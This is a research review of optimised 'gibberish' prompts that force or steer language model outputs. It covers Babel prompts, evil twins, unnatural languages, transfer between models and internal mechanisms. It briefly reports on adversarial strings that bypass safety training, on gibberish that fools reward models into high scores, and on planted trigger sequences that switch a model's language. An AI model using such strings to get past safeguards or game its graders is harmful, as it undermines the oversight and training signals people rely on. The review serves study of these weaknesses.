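Babel prompts are less surprising given how many prompts are possible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible prompts of 20 tokens. Suppose each token of ordinary text is about as hard to guess as a choice among 25 options. Then there are about 25²⁰, or 10²⁸, plausible sentences of the same length. Even if only one prompt in 10⁶⁰ produced a given sentence, 10³⁰ prompts would produce it, about 100 times the number of plausible sentences.

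This is only a heuristic, because the prompts may not be spread over many different sentences. Most of them may lead to the same few replies about unclear questions. The count also doesn't explain how a search finds a working prompt after 256,000 tries, a tiny fraction of 10⁹⁰. The search's success depends on the gradient pointing in a useful direction.

At temperature 0, each prompt leads to one output, so there can't be more outputs than prompts. Prompts of 20 tokens can produce at most one in 32,000 of all possible 21-token strings. This limit matters for random strings but hardly affects ordinary sentences, because they are such a small part of all possible strings.

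*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested this comparison of possible inputs and outputs. In a model with 70 million parameters, it took about eight chosen input tokens to force each random output token, and 33 to force four of them half the time. Counting alone would allow one input token per output token, so the model was much harder to control than that, at least with a simple search that went through the positions once. At Fort's rate, a 20-token prompt would control only two or three random tokens, which fits the Babel search's failure on random strings, although the models and search methods differ.

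### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the same question with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states a system can reach under a given input. They kept a piece of Wikipedia text unchanged and placed a prompt of up to 10 tokens before it. They called an output reachable if some such prompt makes the model produce it at temperature 0. A search can prove that an output is reachable but can't prove that it isn't, so more outputs may be reachable than the search found.

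These experiments tested only the next token. The word that actually followed in the Wikipedia text was reachable at least 97% of the time in all three models. This is only limited evidence of control, because models often give that word a high probability to begin with. The 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability were reachable at least 85% of the time.

A harder test drew target tokens evenly from the model's whole ranking, from most to least likely. The search succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7B. Among the successes, the required prompt length had little to do with the token's original rank, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. A low probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce something. Controlling a whole sentence is harder, because the same prompt must also make the model produce each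 later token.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position mixes information from the prompt and the fixed text. A desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if, at any position i,

dᵢ > k γᵢ

Here dᵢ is the part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the desired output, and γᵢ limits how much of it one prompt token can cancel, so a longer prompt can cancel more. But γᵢ grows exponentially with the size of the layer's weights and inputs, so the limit may rule out very little in practice, and it doesn't cover a complete multi-layer model. *GenCtrl* (2026) instead uses sampling to estimate which outputs a generative model can reach, with probabilistic guarantees.

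Much of the difficulty comes from having to use tokens, because each position in a prompt can supply only one of the 32,000 vectors in the model's vocabulary. Researchers get much more control when they choose the vectors freely. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector at a time and got Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy, and up to 792 tokens of random words. A vector of 2,048 numbers, the size a one-billion-parameter Llama uses, can hold 32,768 bits, while a 20-token prompt holds about 300.

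*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a test that steered models toward answering in German. When the researchers replaced 20 tokens found by search with 20 free vectors, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 97% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93%. They conclude that the token search had limited the method.

For free vectors, there is even a proof that nearly any output is possible. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, consider layers of the kind found in most current transformers:

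g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Layer normalisation (LN) rescales x so that the size of f(LN(x)) never exceeds a fixed bound. For a desired output y, the function that maps x to y − f(LN(x)) is therefore also bounded, so it maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. Since the function is continuous, it leaves at least one point x* unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), so g(x*) = x* + f(LN(x*)) = y. A stack of such layers can also produce any desired output.

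Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't apply to prompts made of tokens. They also used it to make GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 New York Times article, published long after the model was trained. So the fact that a model outputs a particular sentence doesn't prove that the sentence was in its training data, especially when someone has optimised the input.

### Sentences a model was trained to forget

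The same problem affects one of Cherepanova and Zou's experiments. They used a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and searched for prompts that would make it produce each of 60 sentences about the books. They succeeded with 36% of the sentences, compared with 66% for the original model. They conclude that the training made it harder, but not impossible, to make the model produce the content.

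Some of the 60 sentences are false, however. One says that Hermione has a white cat named Snowy, but her cat in the books is ginger and named Crookshanks. Another says that Harry's wand is oak, but it is holly. A search that can target false sentences as well as true ones doesn't show what the model remembers, because the sentence may come from the search rather than the model's memory.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran a better test on the same pair of models in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. Their attack pushed the model to begin with an affirmative reply but contained no information about the right answer. The original model answered 57% of the Harry Potter questions correctly and the retrained one 50%, which suggests that the retrained model still had most of the knowledge.

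They also proposed a way to separate memory from steering, based on the shortest prompt that produces a text:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

A ratio above 1 means that the model must have supplied something the prompt didn't contain. To estimate the ratio, the researchers' program starts with a five-token prompt, removes a token after each success and adds five after each failure. With Pythia-1.4B, the ratio was above 1 for almost half of a set of famous quotations. The researchers never found a prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 random strings, or for news sentences published after the models' training. Babel prompts worked best on targets of up to 10 tokens, at most half the length of the prompt, so most of the targets they produced probably wouldn't count as memorised.

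### Understanding or steering

Cherepanova and Zou ask whether models understand a language of their own that looks like gibberish to people. If Babel were a language, it should be possible to change a word and get a predictable change in the answer, but a single changed token usually ruins the prompt. The results were also close to all or nothing. When Cherepanova and Zou compared the meaning of outputs and targets with an embedding model, most outputs were either nearly identical to the target or clearly different, with few paraphrases in between. (The next section covers searches that aim for a meaning instead of exact words.)

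A search can also find meaningless text that steers a model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers during preference alignment. The researchers trained another model to find token strings that get high scores. Depending on the version of the attack, a top-ranked reward model scored 97.6% to 100% of the resulting gibberish answers higher than GPT-5's answers to the same questions.

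Even when a prompt steers the model, the model may still be reading parts of it. Llama took the name of the Liverpool Gazette from one prompt. After writing the headline about the missing woman, it added that the "above code" was Markdown, a simple formatting language, and that the code generated a title. Perhaps the model had treated the brackets, code words and scattered content words as a broken command to print a headline. But the remark came after the headline, so it may just be a plausible comment on a strange prompt.

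The fragility test can't settle this, because it counted any departure from the target as a failure. If replacing a city's name in a Babel prompt made the model write the same sentence about the new city, the prompt would count as broken, even though the model had evidently used the new name. An experiment could measure how often this happens by replacing only names and numbers and checking whether the same details change in the output.

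## Gibberish that carries the meaning of an ordinary prompt

A Babel prompt succeeds only if the model writes one exact sentence. Researchers have also searched for gibberish that can replace an ordinary prompt and get a similar response from the model. Some of these strings also work in models that weren't used in the search, which has led to claims that language models can read a kind of text that people can't.

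### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, call such a replacement an evil twin, "evil" because people can't read it and "twin" because it works like the original. To find one, they run the original prompt p* through a model and collect 100 replies. A search then looks for the prompt p that makes those replies most probable:

p = argmax Σ log P(dᵢ | p)

Here dᵢ is the i-th reply. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. It also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two prompts' output distributions are:

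KL(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)] over replies d to p*

The divergence is zero only if each reply is as probable under one prompt as under the other. Suppose the original prompt gives two replies probabilities of 0.5 each, and a candidate twin gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then ½ log(0.5/0.9) + ½ log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. The log P(d | p*) term doesn't depend on p, so the search can ignore it and make the replies more probable under p.

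Melamed and colleagues ran the search on Vicuna-7B with the token-swapping method used for Babel prompts. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. For the original "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4, while the twin, a jumble containing "aerate soil" and "ways", had a divergence of 3.7. A typical reply to the original was therefore about 40 times less probable after the twin and more than 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

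The divergence makes GPT-4's question look worse than it is, because the score depends on the exact wording of whole replies. A question that makes the model begin its reply differently scores badly even if the advice about soil is the same. Two prompts can therefore mean the same thing and still have a high divergence.

GPT-4's guesses were also useful starting points for the search. The search beat GPT-4's guess for 54% of 100 prompts when it started from arbitrary tokens, and for 92% when it started from the guess. Some published twins seem to have kept wording from the guess, including one that shares the phrase "data model for a driver on a" with GPT-4's version. Other words came from the search, such as "ways", which isn't in GPT-4's question about soil.

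The twins don't need the foreign letters and symbols that make them look strange. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, leaving only those that occur in English text, and the new twins were about as close to the originals as before. Penalising unnatural text made the twins more readable but moved them further from the originals.

To test whether the twins work on other models, the researchers gave 100 of them to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself. GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the twins, Vicuna-7B for 71, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Every model except Haiku got the top rating for more than half.

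Gemini Pro's result is surprising because the prompts were optimized for Vicuna. If the twins worked only by exploiting a quirk of Vicuna, they should have worked best on that model. More likely, a capable model can guess what someone wants from a jumble that contains "aerate soil" and "ways". Melamed and colleagues didn't test the readable words alone, so we can't tell how much the other tokens contributed to the transfer.

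The tokens outside the few readable words also mattered, at least within the original models. When Melamed and colleagues replaced one token at a time with an unknown-token marker, the output generally changed more for the twins than for the original prompts. They had expected only the few readable words to matter.

### What each token does

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evil twins are not that evil* that these prompts are less mysterious than they look. They recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued fragments of Wikipedia sentences at temperature 0, then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Like Babel prompts, each of these twins matches a single continuation, 8.4 tokens long on average, rather than a range of replies. The team studied 208 twins and repeated the main tests on five other models.

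They first deleted tokens from each prompt for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one token, and those lost an average of 2.6 of their ten. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-linguistic tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the rest. The search must fill exactly ten positions, so some tokens are probably just filler.

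The last token could almost never be deleted, and it often leads naturally into the continuation. One prompt ended in "deep intuitive", and the model continued with "understanding of the human condition". Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this against the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the gibberish never occur there, but the pair of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first is typically about as common as pairs in natural text.

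Next, they tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens in every remaining position. For 76% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average token had 303 such substitutes, but half had 15 or fewer. Tokens with few substitutes were usually keywords, and their substitutes had related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Tokens with many substitutes were fillers, which could be replaced by many unrelated tokens but couldn't be deleted.

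Even 303 substitutes are only 3% of the 10,000 tokens the researchers tried. One fixed marker would therefore usually disturb the output, even in a position that hundreds of other tokens could fill, which helps reconcile their results with those of Melamed and colleagues. The small share of working substitutes also helps explain why Babel prompts break so easily.

Some replacements changed the continuation in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one gibberish prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". So a model can use a name in a gibberish prompt much as it would in a sentence. To see how general this is, Rakotonirina and colleagues took the roughly 3% of cases in which exactly one word of the continuation changed. In 59% of those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, which is a weak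 tendency because unrelated words would give about 50%.

They also expected that the order of the tokens before the last one wouldn't matter, but it did. The researchers measured the overlap between old and new continuations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and only 0.06 when they left the last one in place. Shuffling also breaks up words made of several tokens, which may partly explain the low scores.

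### How far ordinary prompts behave alike

The same tests on the original Wikipedia fragments gave similar results. Almost all the fragments could lose tokens without changing the continuation. On average, 61% of their tokens were unnecessary, compared with about 20% in the gibberish. The last token again mattered most, and the others again included keywords and fillers.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the natural fragments were about four times as long and their opening words may hardly affect the model's output. But 95% of the fragments also had unnecessary tokens among their last ten, so length isn't the whole explanation. Much of the preceding text often seems to have no effect on the next few words a model produces, whether or not that text makes sense.

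The similarity was weaker in OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model in the study. 27% of its gibberish prompts could lose a token, compared with 92% of its natural ones. The findings may therefore apply less well to chat assistants.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, made twins for 17 open models and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. The small model's tokenizer has only whole words, so its twins consist of real words. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." is a list of unrelated words that includes "Tom" and ends in "dancers" and a full stop. In both the original and the twin, deleting the full stop changed the output far more than deleting any other token. The next most influential token was "Tom" in the original but "Bee" in the twin, so a word shared with the original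 isn't necessarily the one that matters in the twin.

Across the models, the most influential tokens in both natural prompts and twins were mainly nouns and punctuation. The twins also contained more words rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may have learned less about rare tokens, which could give those tokens a stronger effect during the search.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, offer a simpler explanation for the gibberish. The usual search asks how probable the answer is after a prompt, but never how probable the prompt itself is. Since there are far more meaningless strings than sentences, it has little reason to end on a sentence. Their method looks for questions that make the following sum small:

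−log P(answer | question) − log P(question)

The added term penalises improbable questions. The search starts from a readable guess, makes small random edits and accepts or rejects each one according to both terms. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it produced much more readable questions than the usual searches, and the right answers were only slightly less probable than after the original questions.

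However, the readable questions often differed in meaning from the originals. One original question was about who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles. The new question, which also led to "Roger Federer", was about an award for the world's best men's player in 2018. Many questions have the same two-word answer, so a search that uses only the answer can't recover the original question.

### Strings that several models can translate back

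Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tried to preserve the meaning more directly. They looked for strings that seem like noise to people but that a model can translate back into the original text. The search maximises

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

where S is the original text, x is the candidate string, M is one of the models taking part and t is a task such as translating the string into ordinary language. The sum is high when all the models would probably recover the original.

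The search first shuffles the words of the original prompt and inserts exclamation marks among them. In each round, it uses Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B separately to generate candidates that each change a single token. It converts the candidates back into text, because the two models have different tokenizers, and keeps the one that scores best across both.

Duan and colleagues then used the strings as background for questions in plain English. One set contained 100 texts that GPT-3.5 had written about invented companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. In a typical one, EcoGardens launches a new sustainable packaging initiative. The other set contained 100 easy math problems from GSM8K. The table gives each model's accuracy with the natural text, with the shuffled words and added symbols that the search started from, and with the finished gibberish.

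| Model | Facts, natural | Facts, shuffled | Facts, gibberish | Arithmetic, natural | Arithmetic, shuffled | Arithmetic, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
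| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of the five models not used in search | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The models outside the search kept 82% of their accuracy on natural prompts for the facts and 62% for the arithmetic. Their arithmetic accuracy was 54%, but NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025) reports the share they kept, 61.6%, as the accuracy itself. The article also says the strings have "no recognizable words", although its own example contains "stock", "last" and "20%".

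The factual questions are fairly easy to answer from keywords. If the question is which company launched an initiative, the only company name in the string is a good guess. The arithmetic is a better test because the model has to work out what each number refers to.

In the main arithmetic test, Llama-3-8B scored 50% with gibberish and 58% with natural text. When Duan and colleagues gave the text and the question in separate turns of a conversation, it scored 40% with gibberish and 77% with natural text. The format of the main test may therefore have lowered the score on natural text, making the gibberish look almost as clear as English.

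Models don't need instruction tuning to do this. When given eight worked examples in ordinary language, the pretrained-only versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the gibberish arithmetic problems, about half of what they achieved with natural text.

### Picking out keywords and putting them in order

Duan and colleagues propose that a model first picks out the keywords and then works out how they fit together as it reads the question. To test the first step, they deleted one token at a time and measured the effect on the model's final-layer representation at the end of the text:

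importance of token i = ‖h(x) − h(x without token i)‖

Here h is that representation, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. In Llama-3-8B, tokens that also appeared in the original text generally had more effect than the others.

Picking out keywords can't explain the main result, however, because the shuffled texts also contained the original words. If the models had used only those words, the finished gibberish would have worked no better than the shuffled texts. The search must have improved the word order, added useful tokens, or both.

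The second step concerns order. One problem says that Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before. In the gibberish version, words like "twice", "before" and "sold" are out of order, but a question about the year before could help the model put them together. Duan and colleagues compared the model's representations of the gibberish and natural versions as it read more of the question. The representations became much more similar when the model reached the question's main words.

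That would probably happen anyway. Both versions end with the same question, so their representations should become more alike as the model reads it, even if the preceding texts have nothing in common. The paper shows three examples and doesn't compare them with an unrelated text followed by the same question.

The researchers also converted representations from intermediate layers into words to see whether the model had reordered the text. In one example, the keywords "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives" came out in almost the same order, with "a" repeated between them and a few words added at the end. The Brandon example shows more rearrangement, but it is also full of repetitions. These measurements provide little evidence that the question helps, though the idea is plausible.

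### Is the gibberish a feature?

The paper's title echoes a well-known 2019 argument that image classifiers respond to real patterns people don't notice. For the comparison to hold, the unreadable part of a string should carry some of the meaning.

When Duan and colleagues banned the original prompt's tokens from the search and started it without any natural words, performance was much worse, though they don't give figures. They also acknowledge that their strings "inevitably" contain tokens from the original. Much of the meaning therefore seems to be in ordinary words that remained after the search.

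The added tokens may still help. One published string mixes symbols with "sentence", "grammar level" and "Parse", which look like pieces of a request to analyse a text. The search favoured strings that models could translate, so it may have found words that prompt a model to translate. Nobody has measured how common such words are or what happens when they are removed.

In another comparison, the researchers kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in the original arithmetic problems. Even with 70%, Llama-3-70B solved only 24% of the problems, compared with 75% when they were written in gibberish. But deleting tokens can remove numbers needed for the answer. In the published example, a seastar has 14 arms, and the 70% version leaves out the 14 while the gibberish version keeps it. The two versions therefore differ in how much information they contain, as well as in how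 they look.

The main experiments show that the strings don't depend entirely on quirks of Mistral and Vicuna, because GPT-4o and the others could use them. A random arrangement of the original words isn't enough either, since the search roughly doubled accuracy on the arithmetic. Models may still be reading ordinary words in a partly restored order, surrounded by noise. Deleting everything except the surviving original words, without changing their order, would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the unreadable tokens would be contributing nothing.

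### Training on gibberish instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from gibberish. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions because the search couldn't handle long ones. They then fine-tuned three pretrained models on gibberish versions of the instructions, paired with the normal answers. These models won about half the time against models trained on the readable instructions, in comparisons judged by a language model.

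Two other versions of the training set, one with random tokens in place of each instruction and one with empty instructions, show how much the instructions mattered. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from many datasets.

| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Gibberish | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
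| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

In the two smaller models, empty instructions did nearly as well as gibberish. Readable instructions evidently weren't necessary for Llama-3-8B on the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 57.9% after training with empty instructions, 56.3% with random ones, 55.2% with gibberish and 54.5% with natural instructions.

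This fits earlier findings. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training a model on responses alone can teach it to follow instructions, presumably because pretraining has already taught it much about which replies suit which requests. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) found that models trained on task descriptions stripped of their meaning could do about as well as models trained on the full ones. A good score after training on strange instructions is therefore weak evidence that the model understood them.

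The 70-billion-parameter model provides better evidence, because gibberish instructions beat empty ones by almost 12 points. Something in the gibberish was useful, but it may again have been the surviving words. Duan and colleagues didn't rule this out by training a model on the original words in random order.

In another experiment, models trained on gibberish versions of GSM8K problems solved 31.8% of new ones, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the natural versions. Training on scrambled words similarly helped Llama 2 read other scrambled words. The models trained on gibberish may have learned the patterns that the search produces, or become better at finding words among symbols.

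### Transfer between models

Transfer also matters to attackers, because someone who can't see a model's weights could run the search on an open model and reuse the string it finds. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that strings optimised to bypass safety training transferred inconsistently among 13 open models.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, measured how well prompts transfer between models on simple facts, such as a person's place of birth. They used AutoPrompt to find a five-token prompt for each of 41 kinds of fact. Prompts made for BERT gave the right answer 50.1% of the time in BERT but averaged only 26.9% across 15 models, the same score as always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact.

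Using two models in the search sometimes helped. The average rose to 29.5% when BERT proposed the prompts and a large T5 model chose among them, but other pairs made little difference or did worse than one model alone. The prompts from BERT and T5 contained more real English words than those from BERT alone (86% against 82%) and depended somewhat less on word order. But another pair's prompts contained 89% real words and transferred no better than BERT's own, so real words alone don't make a prompt transfer.

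The studies disagree about how model size affects whether a prompt works in other models. Melamed and colleagues found that evil twins made for larger Pythia models worked well in smaller ones, but less well the other way round. *RLPrompt* (2022) reports the reverse for classification prompts, and in the study of simple facts, prompts from larger models lost more accuracy when used on other models. The tasks differ, since an evil twin has to reproduce a whole distribution of replies, while a classification prompt only has to produce the right label.

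Optimised prompts can still transfer between current models, at least when the prompts give readable guidance. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts optimised for other models.

Current models can also write hard-to-read text for one another without a token search. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress long passages without worrying about human readers. The compressed texts mix abbreviations, symbols, emojis and several languages. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, their average perplexity was 109, compared with 7.7 for the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

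How well other models could read these texts depended on which model had written them. On 214 questions about long passages, six models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy with GPT-5.4's versions, but only about 74% to 81% with Kimi's. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 compressed texts the least, shortening them by roughly 75%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro shortened them by more than 95%. GPT-5.4's versions may therefore have been easier to read partly because they kept more of the original information.

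## Attention, confidence and internal activity under meaningless prompts

Most of the experiments so far compared prompts by the answers they produced. But a model could give the same answer to an ordinary prompt and a garbled one while processing them very differently. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for such differences in perplexity, attention, output entropy and the activity of individual units.

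### Confident answers to improbable prompts

The experiments tested two small pretrained models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, on facts such as which continent a place belongs to. The model was given the name of the place followed by a prompt, and had to complete the text with the answer.

People wrote the human prompts, such as "belongs to the continent of". AutoPrompt produced the discrete prompts, which are five tokens long. One for the continent task contained "Antarctica", "sequels" and "Station". OptiPrompt, another program, produced the continuous prompts, which are five vectors that don't correspond to any tokens and so can't be typed. Both programs used 1,000 example facts for each kind of fact. The table shows averages over 21 kinds of fact for the smaller model and 24 for the larger one.

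| Measure | Model | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | OPT-350m | 29.5% | 43.4% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy | OPT-1.3b | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | OPT-350m | 600 | 40,900 | not measured |
| Perplexity of the prompt | OPT-1.3b | 400 | 30,300 | not measured |
| Output entropy | OPT-350m | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Output entropy | OPT-1.3b | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

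Discrete prompts had about 70 times the perplexity of human ones, yet the models were more confident after them, spreading their probabilities less widely. If the entropies use natural logarithms, which the paper doesn't specify, the entropy of 5.0 after human prompts corresponds to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens, and the 2.1 after discrete prompts to a choice among about 8.

The low entropy under optimised prompts is largely a product of the search that finds them. The search selects prompts that make the right answers more probable, and a high probability for one token leaves less for the others. Meaningless input doesn't generally lower entropy. In Hryszko's tests of transformers, random characters left the next-token probabilities somewhat more spread out than ordinary text or an empty prompt did.

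The search may also explain part of the gain in accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable of all 50,265 tokens. After words like "is located in", a model can sensibly continue with "the", which would count as an error. A search can avoid this by favouring prompts that lead the model to give the answer immediately.

The search can also favour prompts that make common answers more likely. When the researchers ran both programs on untrained versions of OPT-1.3b, the discrete prompts almost always scored 0%, but the best continuous ones produced the most common answer for a given kind of fact. An untrained network contains no information about geography, so that answer must have come from the examples used in the search. Always giving the most common answer scored 26.9% on the similar set of facts described in the previous section, not far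 below the score of the human prompts here.

### How many tokens receive the attention

Kervadec and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's attention is by calculating the smallest share of tokens that together receive 90% of it. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. If each receives 10% of the attention, nine tokens are needed to reach 90%, so the score is 90%. If one receives 70%, another 15% and a third 5%, those three are enough and the score is 30%.

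| Model | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 34.4% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| OPT-1.3b | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |

In the smaller model, attention was narrower for optimised prompts than for human ones, but for a ten-token input the gap between human and discrete prompts was less than half a token. The scores of individual prompts also overlapped, ranging from 29.2% to 39.7% for human prompts and from 27.3% to 32.5% for discrete ones. The paper calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they show the spread of the middle 95% of prompts, so the averages may still differ reliably. Continuous prompts ranged from 21.1% to 25.5% and didn't overlap with either group.

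In the larger model, the average scores for each kind of prompt were only about two points apart, while scores within each kind ranged from about 15% to at least 75%. The paper's claim that optimised prompts focus attention on fewer tokens is therefore well supported only in OPT-350m.

The score also depends on prompt length, since a single dominant token makes up 10% of a ten-token prompt but 20% of a five-token one. The optimised prompts always had five tokens, while the human prompts averaged five. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the search may have put useful information in only some of the five positions. That would fit the later finding that many gibberish prompts contain filler.

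### A separate pathway for gibberish

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, a large set of units that process one token's representation at a time. Kervadec and colleagues recorded which of these units each prompt activated and compared prompts for the same kind of fact:

overlap = units active for both prompts / units active for at least one of them

If two prompts activate 100 units each and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Prompts of the same type had overlaps of 33% to 66%, and prompts of different types had overlaps of 13% to 26%. Even two prompts of different types therefore shared roughly a quarter to two fifths of their active units, assuming that they activated equally many.

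A simple classifier could also use the units in any single layer to tell the types apart, even on kinds of fact it hadn't seen in training. Among prompts of the same type, those that activated more of the same units led to the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.66. There was almost no such relationship between prompts of different types.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway to process unnatural language". To find out what this pathway might contain, they looked for units that were often active for one type of prompt, rarely active for the others, and influential on the output. They found 14 such units for human prompts, 4 for discrete prompts and 58 for continuous prompts in OPT-350m. On Wikipedia text, the units for human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, such as "noticed" and "really". Those for discrete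 prompts often responded to programming terms, such as "filename" and "iterator", and those for continuous prompts often responded to punctuation and non-Latin characters.

The account of discrete prompts therefore rests on only four of the model's tens of thousands of units. OPT-1.3b also had only four, which responded to more ordinary words. The selection procedure guarantees that the groups differ, and it would probably also find distinctive units for recipes and legal contracts. The researchers didn't switch any units off, so they couldn't tell whether the model needed them to answer.

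### Tests of the separate pathway

In their follow-up to the evil twins study, Melamed and colleagues switched features off. They first trained classifiers to tell twins from the original prompts by the internal representation of the last token. The classifiers needed only a small number of the representation's features to reach high accuracy. The same method could barely distinguish natural prompts from randomly generated ones. This is strange because random strings are at least as unlike ordinary text as twins are, and Cherepanova and Zou had found that random strings formed their own cluster in Llama models. If the result is right, the classifiers detect something particular to optimised prompts and not just strange text.

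Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive features to zero and measured how much the ten most probable next tokens changed. Because twins easily stop working when a token changes, they expected a larger effect on twins than on ordinary prompts. In most layers the effect was about the same for both. It was also larger than the effect of removing random features, so the distinctive features do contribute to the output. The similarity between twins and ordinary prompts is evidence against a pathway that only gibberish uses, at least in these models, which had up to three billion parameters.

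The researchers also turned the last token's representation at each layer into next-token probabilities and compared these probabilities for the twin and the original. In instruction-tuned models from several families, the two sets of probabilities were similar in the early layers, moved apart in the middle and became similar again in the last few. In models with only pretraining, they tended to differ more, beginning with the earliest layers.

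The similarity at the end is unsurprising because the researchers kept only twins whose final outputs were close to those of the originals. The similarity at the beginning may come from the chat template. If the template puts the same token at the end of both prompts, that token's early representations will be nearly identical whatever the prompts contain. These similarities therefore provide little evidence of how the models process the gibberish.

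Differences in active units could also arise because optimised prompts contain more tokens that are rare in the training data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models process rare tokens by a different computation. In their copying task, the prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to predict D. They searched five Pythia models for circuits (sets of internal connections that are enough to do a task) for rare, intermediate and common tokens.

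The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency found different circuits. In a separate check, the same methods found two different computations in small models trained to follow two different rules, so they can detect a real difference.

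Makou and colleagues studied copying rather than optimised prompts, but their result weakens the case for inferring different processing from different components. Researchers could test the pathway hypothesis in a similar way by finding the units a model needs for human prompts and checking whether it can answer the optimised prompts with those units alone.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models, which their developers had trained to switch from English to French or German after certain strange three-word Latin sequences. The researchers identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was already in French or German. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, an overlap of 18% to 43% by the formula above. They conclude that the triggers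 use the model's existing language components instead of forming new ones.

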